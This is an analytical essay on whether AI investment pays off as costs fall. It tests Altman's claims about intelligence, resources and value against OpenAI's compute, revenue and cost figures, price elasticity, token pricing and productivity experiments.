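How much of an advantage the leader keeps as costs fall depends on the measure. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a user with a fixed budget and compares that user's loss with the loss of the best model. Since loss has a floor, the leader's advantage by this measure must eventually shrink. On Altman's logarithmic scale it need not shrink, because a company that spends ten times as much as an equally efficient rival stays one level ahead. Customers will pay for that level only if it lets them do something that the cheaper model cannot.

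A lead can also be worth more than it earns at the time. Customers may stay with a supplier whose model they have built into their work, and a better model may help its developer build the next one. Amodei, writing about countries rather than companies, thought it at least possible that AI's help in making smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If so, the $90 billion should be compared with all the later profits, and it might be cheap. But this is a further assumption, and a company that relies on it must keep buying new leads until its advantage becomes durable.

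### Whether lower prices raise revenue

Even a developer with no rivals would have to ask what a price cut does to revenue. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand. If it is constant at ε, use is proportional to price raised to the power −ε, and revenue, which is price times use, is proportional to price raised to the power 1−ε. After a tenfold price cut:

| Elasticity | Use | Revenue |
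|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as high | up about 58% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as high | down about 37% |

So Altman's claim in *Three Observations* that "lower prices lead to much more use" is compatible with falling revenue. Use could grow more than sixfold and the seller's revenue could still fall.

Altman made the same argument more fully at Stanford in June 2026. According to 李's Chinese report, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*, he said that demand for intelligence had almost no natural limit and compared it with electricity, saying people would use more if the price fell tenfold. He expected each person to run dozens of agents, and compute to stay scarce for as long as AI kept improving. The electricity comparison supports only the claim that use rises as the price falls, not how much it rises. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) goes further, claiming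 that every tenfold cost reduction expands the market more than tenfold. Altman's argument needs this to be true, but the paper asserts it without measuring it.

*Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (Axios, 2026) reported Altman's figure that the heaviest user at OpenAI went from about 100,000 tokens a month to a million times as many in a little over six years. Even after Du's 600-fold fall in prices, that user's monthly bill would be more than 1,600 times as large. But OpenAI's employees presumably do not pay for their tokens, and today's models can do work that no amount of cheap output from a 2020 model could have done. The growth mixes the effects of lower prices and better models. Altman also forecast another millionfold rise in use, according to the Miami Herald. If prices fall tenfold a year, use would have to rise that much in less than six years for spending to grow.

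Evidence from paying customers is better, but mixed. In June 2026 Altman called token costs "a huge issue" (Morales, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*). He said cost had become the second most common concern he heard from customers, and he repeated a joke about companies that had spent their whole 2026 budget in the first quarter. This is partly good news for OpenAI, since customers whose bills rise while prices fall are increasing their use by more than enough to offset the cuts. However, some were probably switching to more expensive models or giving models longer tasks, and neither is strong evidence about elasticity.

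Customers' budgets also limit how much revenue price cuts can bring. A company that fixes its yearly spending on AI has an elasticity of exactly 1, because any price cut buys it more tokens but brings the seller no more money. 许 reported in July, in *AI将转向“按结果付费”？*, that rising token bills had already led several companies to cut back. If many customers cap their spending, cheaper AI will spread further without repaying larger investments.

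OpenAI has been looking for an alternative to selling tokens. In Cheeky Pint's October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), which includes a chapter titled "Token pricing is fake", Altman said he disliked the token as a billing unit. According to Huxiu's translation, OpenAI had planned to charge by the task for its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even at the risk of paying for padding, because they did not trust a price they could not check.

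Their objection makes sense. Under token pricing, a model that finishes the job with fewer tokens saves the customer money, but if OpenAI charges a fixed amount per job, it keeps the saving until a competitor undercuts it. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, nevertheless expects businesses to move towards paying for outcomes within a year (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers already have that option for work such as customer support. Such contracts could raise the share of AI's value that the developer captures, but they also leave OpenAI to pay for failed jobs.

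For now, AI developers need not cut prices as their costs fall, because demand exceeds supply. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted OpenAI's September price changes as a sign that it lacked the computing power for always-on assistants. But if the data centres that investors are financing succeed, they will ease this scarcity, so scarcity cannot protect the return on all of them.

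Altman's claims about costs and investment do not contradict each other. Costs can fall tenfold a year while investment grows tenfold and repays itself, provided that developers keep finding buyers for the newest level of AI before the previous one becomes cheap, or that demand for older levels grows faster than their prices fall. *Three Observations* hints that demand will grow this fast but does not address how long a lead lasts. Such growth in demand looks plausible in late 2026, because use is rising so quickly that suppliers struggle to keep up. The evidence on leads is less favorable, because followers have often caught up in less than a year, and the faster costs fall, the more each leader has to earn in that time.

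## Whether the claims can be tested, and what OpenAI's accounts show

Testing whether value grows super-exponentially with intelligence would require measuring intelligence in equal steps, but there is no agreed definition of an equal step, and *Three Observations* does not propose one. The claim about resources offers a way around this problem, because OpenAI has published the computing capacity it used and the revenue it earned each year.

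### The missing unit

If a model's value is 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2, 1,000 at level 3, and so on, value grows exponentially with level. Keeping only levels 1, 4 and 9 and renaming them 1, 2 and 3 makes the growth super-exponential, with values of 10, 10,000 and 1,000,000,000. Numbering each level by its value instead makes the growth linear. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and the choice of scale doesn't change how useful the models are.

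Altman's first claim equates intelligence with the log of resources, and he could argue that this fixes the scale. But if the log defines intelligence, the claim is true by definition and is not an observation. If it is an observation, someone must first have measured intelligence in another way, and the units of that measure still need to be specified.

Many jobs also require only a certain level of intelligence, and a smarter model adds little to them once it is reliable. Being able to prove theorems, for example, does not make a payroll clerk much better at running payroll. In research, the gains may instead become enormous above some level. How value rises with intelligence across the whole economy therefore depends on how much work of each kind there is at each level, and the choice of unit cannot settle that.

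The best defence of the logarithmic scale comes from the statistics of intelligence tests. In item response theory, psychologists model a person's chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. For a typical question, easy or hard, the chance climbs from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI benchmark scores follow similar curves when plotted against the log of effective compute, and most climb from 10% to 90% over about one tenfold increase. Plotted against compute itself, the curves would be lopsided, and far wider for hard benchmarks than for easy ones. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore has about the same effect on test scores at any starting level. Matching the two kinds of curve suggests that this increase corresponds to roughly 50 IQ points, give or take a factor of two.

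That is a reasonable case for the scale, though benchmarks are weak evidence for it. Their designers choose questions that current models can partly answer and retire a test once models have solved it, so the similar widths may reflect those choices. The exchange rate also implies that the range of about 90 IQ points containing most people would correspond to nearly a hundredfold difference in effective compute, yet human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use.

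Even a natural scale for test scores would not show how value grows along it. The first models to reach a new level of difficulty may earn more than later models at the same level, because many easy and valuable problems there may still be unsolved. Once a wide range of models is on sale, customers can send each task to the cheapest one that does it reliably, and prices may settle near the cost of running each model. Under the usual training recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute costs only about three times as much to run. If prices followed that cost, each level would multiply the revenue from a given amount of work by about 3.2, so the return exponent k would be 0.5.

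### Taking intelligence out of the argument

The formula for k combines the first and third claims, which eliminates intelligence as a variable. Using a different scale for intelligence means changing both claims to match, but the relation between value and resources stays the same.

That relation is testable. Between any two dates,

k = log(V2/V1) / log(R2/R1)

If Altman's third claim is right, k should rise from one period to the next.

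Benchmark scores cannot replace figures for value here. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviewed research on scaling and found three recurring reasons why a higher score may not justify spending more. Some studies count a question as solved if any one of many answers is right, some let the system use information it would not have in real use, and some leave out costs. Revenue avoids the first two problems because customers pay for the answers they get, but it does not show costs, which have to be checked in OpenAI's accounts.

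### Compute and revenue from 2023 to 2025

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief published the company's computing capacity alongside its revenue run rate (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Capacity is measured in gigawatts of electrical power, and the run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Year | Capacity (GW) | Run rate ($bn) | Run rate per GW ($bn) |
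|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 20 | 10.5 |

Over the two years, k is 1.02, so revenue grew almost exactly in proportion to capacity, which is exponential growth in Altman's unit. k rises from 1.00 in the first year to 1.04 in the second, but rounding could easily produce that difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for an error of up to 50 megawatts in each capacity figure. An error of that size in the 2023 figure alone could put the two-year k anywhere from 0.91 to 1.14.

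The result also depends on how one counts resources. Newer chips do more calculation for the same power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), drawing on leaked accounts, gives actual revenue of $3.7 billion and an operating loss of $8.78 billion for 2024, and $13.07 billion and $20.92 billion for 2025. Adding revenue and losses gives operating costs of about $12.5 billion in 2024 and $34 billion in 2025.

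| Measure of resources | Period | Growth in resources | Growth in revenue | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2023–2025 | 9.5-fold | 10-fold (run rate) | 1.02 |
| Chips, as H100 equivalents | 2023–2025 | 17-fold | 10-fold (run rate) | 0.81 |
| Spending on cloud computing | 2024–2025 | 2.4-fold | 3.5-fold (actual) | 1.44 |
| All operating costs | 2024–2025 | 2.7-fold | 3.5-fold (actual) | 1.26 |

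OpenAI's resources grew faster than its revenue when measured in computation, as in the scaling laws, but more slowly when measured in dollars, which is what investors pay. Much of the difference comes from the falling price of computation, so Altman's second claim accounts for some of what the post attributes to his third.

A k above 1 in dollars is good news for OpenAI, but the company started from a low base. It took in 30 cents for every dollar of operating costs in 2024 and 38 cents in 2025. If k stayed at 1.26, costs would have to grow another fortyfold, to more than $1.3 trillion a year, before revenue covered them. OpenAI could break even much sooner by holding back costs that do not have to grow with sales. Sales and marketing, for instance, went from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in one year. (OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was nearly $39 billion, but a large part of that was a one-time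 accounting adjustment.)

All of this rests on two or three data points, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Friar writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. But OpenAI also rents more compute because it has more customers to serve. Revenue could also track compute without the models getting better. If OpenAI had frozen its models in 2023 and found ten times as many customers, it would have needed about ten times the compute, and k would still have been about 1.

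Some of the compute goes into better models. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that research had the larger share in 2024. The capacity serving customers therefore grew faster than total capacity, and revenue per gigawatt of customer-serving capacity probably fell.

Revenue can also be a poor measure of social value, which is what Altman's claim is about. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million paying subscribers. OpenAI's accounts show the other users mainly as a cost, however much they benefit. If competition or free use lets customers keep a growing share of the benefit, value to society could be rising super-exponentially while revenue is not. That would support Altman's third claim, but not his conclusion about investment.

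### Run rate, revenue and forecasts in 2026

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced that figure to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales made through partners. The run rate was about $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method.

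Actual revenue was lower again. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, and $10 billion in the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The company's July forecast of about $36 billion for the whole year looks about right, since a first quarter at January's annualized run rate of $20 billion and a fourth at September's would bring the total to roughly $34 billion.

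Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. If the revenue forecast holds, revenue per dollar of compute will fall from 80 cents to 72 cents, and k for the year will be about 0.9. Some of that spending pays for capacity that will earn more later, so one year with k below 1 does not show a lasting decline. But on a super-exponential curve, k should have risen from the previous year's 1.44.

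OpenAI's published capacity series ends with 2025. At the old ratio of revenue to power, a $50 billion run rate would correspond to about 4.8 gigawatts. If OpenAI was running on less than that in September, it was earning more revenue per gigawatt than before. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other records that one site in Abilene, Texas, had reached 824 megawatts by July. The larger figures in the news are for contracted capacity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had signed for 10 gigawatts in the United States, years before most of it could be running.

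Anthropic's results show that revenue doesn't closely follow compute from one company to another. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, by OpenAI's estimate, yet its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion. OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, or $9.4 billion if raised by 40%, the size of September's accounting gap. Revenue evidently also depends a good deal on what a company sells and to whom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year. Growth picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That fits Altman's view that better models bring in more money, though Brockman also credited coding tools and a new workplace product.

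In the October podcast interview, Altman gave a better reason than near-limitless demand to expect returns on large sums. According to Huxiu's translation, he said that a few years ago, spending more than a dollar on compute for a single problem helped little. Now, he said, a user can assign a whole team of agents to a problem, or run 10,000 teams at once, and he believes the amount worth spending on a single problem is growing exponentially.

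Altman added that he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than a single superintelligence. This preference is in tension with the third observation, which attributes the value to raising the level of intelligence. If the gains come from running more agents at a similar level, doubling the compute about doubles the work done, and k should be near 1.

OpenAI's long-range plans also imply a k near 1. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives projections from a July presentation reported by the Financial Times. OpenAI expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. It also expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and burn $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. In February it had given investors a compute target of about $600 billion, though that figure and the $856 billion may cover different things. Kim, in *OpenAI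 Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, describes an investor memo with a planned capacity of 30 gigawatts by 2030. Together, the presentation and the memo imply revenue of just under $12 billion per gigawatt in 2030, compared with $10.5 billion in 2025, and a k of 1.04 over the five years.

Spending growth slows sharply in the same plan. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, a total of $856 billion implies growth of about 65% a year, after spending tripled in one year. That is still exponential, but at that rate it takes more than four and a half years to gain one of Altman's levels through spending alone.

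OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt was at the low end of what long-term tenants pay for data-centre capacity alone. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build, and he used a figure of $40 billion for the revenue it generates each year. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared that revenue figure with data-centre contracts and found prices near it in deals lasting three to six months. Tenants on five-year contracts paid between about $10 billion and $19 billion per gigawatt a year.

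### Suppliers that are also investors

OpenAI can run at a loss because investors keep funding it, and several of them are also its suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out computing power, $30 billion from Nvidia, and $30 billion from SoftBank. Six months later, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

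Critics call this circular financing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* summarizes their case against an earlier plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion. Nvidia's money would return to it as chip sales, which the stock market values at several times their amount. Telecom suppliers similarly lent to their own customers in the late 1990s, and were left with spare capacity and damaged balance sheets when demand collapsed. An important difference, The Decoder notes, is that AI companies already have products that people pay for.

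This criticism barely affects the estimates of k, since Nvidia's investment doesn't count as OpenAI's revenue, but it makes the funding rounds weaker evidence that investors find the argument convincing. Suppliers and outside investors face different risks. If a supplier makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and a customer spends a $10 billion investment from the supplier entirely on its products, the supplier gets shares priced at $10 billion for $5 billion in costs. If the shares then lose 40% of their value, the supplier can still come out $1 billion ahead, while an outside investor who put in $10 billion at the same price would lose $4 billion.

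Suppliers and other partners also carry part of the cost. Stan notes that OpenAI's projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its compute plans were far above February's target, because partners are financing much of the construction. OpenAI still owes those partners rent. According to Deutscher's account of the November funding round, OpenAI had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, and was raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

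### Measuring what a better model is worth

Experiments, unlike company accounts, can separate the value of a better model from the value of more customers. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. For every tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher, and earned 16.1% more per minute.

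A gain of 16.1% per level means a k of about 0.065. That is far below 1, but one model can serve millions of people, so the gain may still repay its cost. If each level raises the output of workers who produce $1 trillion a year by 16.1%, going from a $1 billion model to a $10 billion model costs an extra $9 billion and adds $161 billion of output a year. The next level costs $90 billion more and adds $187 billion a year. The one after that costs another $900 billion and adds $217 billion a year, so it would take more than four years to pay for itself even if the developer captured every dollar. Value grows exponentially in this example and easily justifies the first two tenfold increases in spending, but the third is hard to justify.

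Merali later repeated the exercise with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time they needed for a task by about 8%. Merali attributed 56% of that gain to greater compute and the rest to better algorithms. Gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools and work through several steps, the kind of work AI companies now most want to sell.

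These experiments probably understate the value of better models. Merali measured how much a model helped professionals with tasks they already did. This method can't measure the value of a model that takes over a whole job or does something no translator or consultant could, and Altman's claim depends on gains of that kind.
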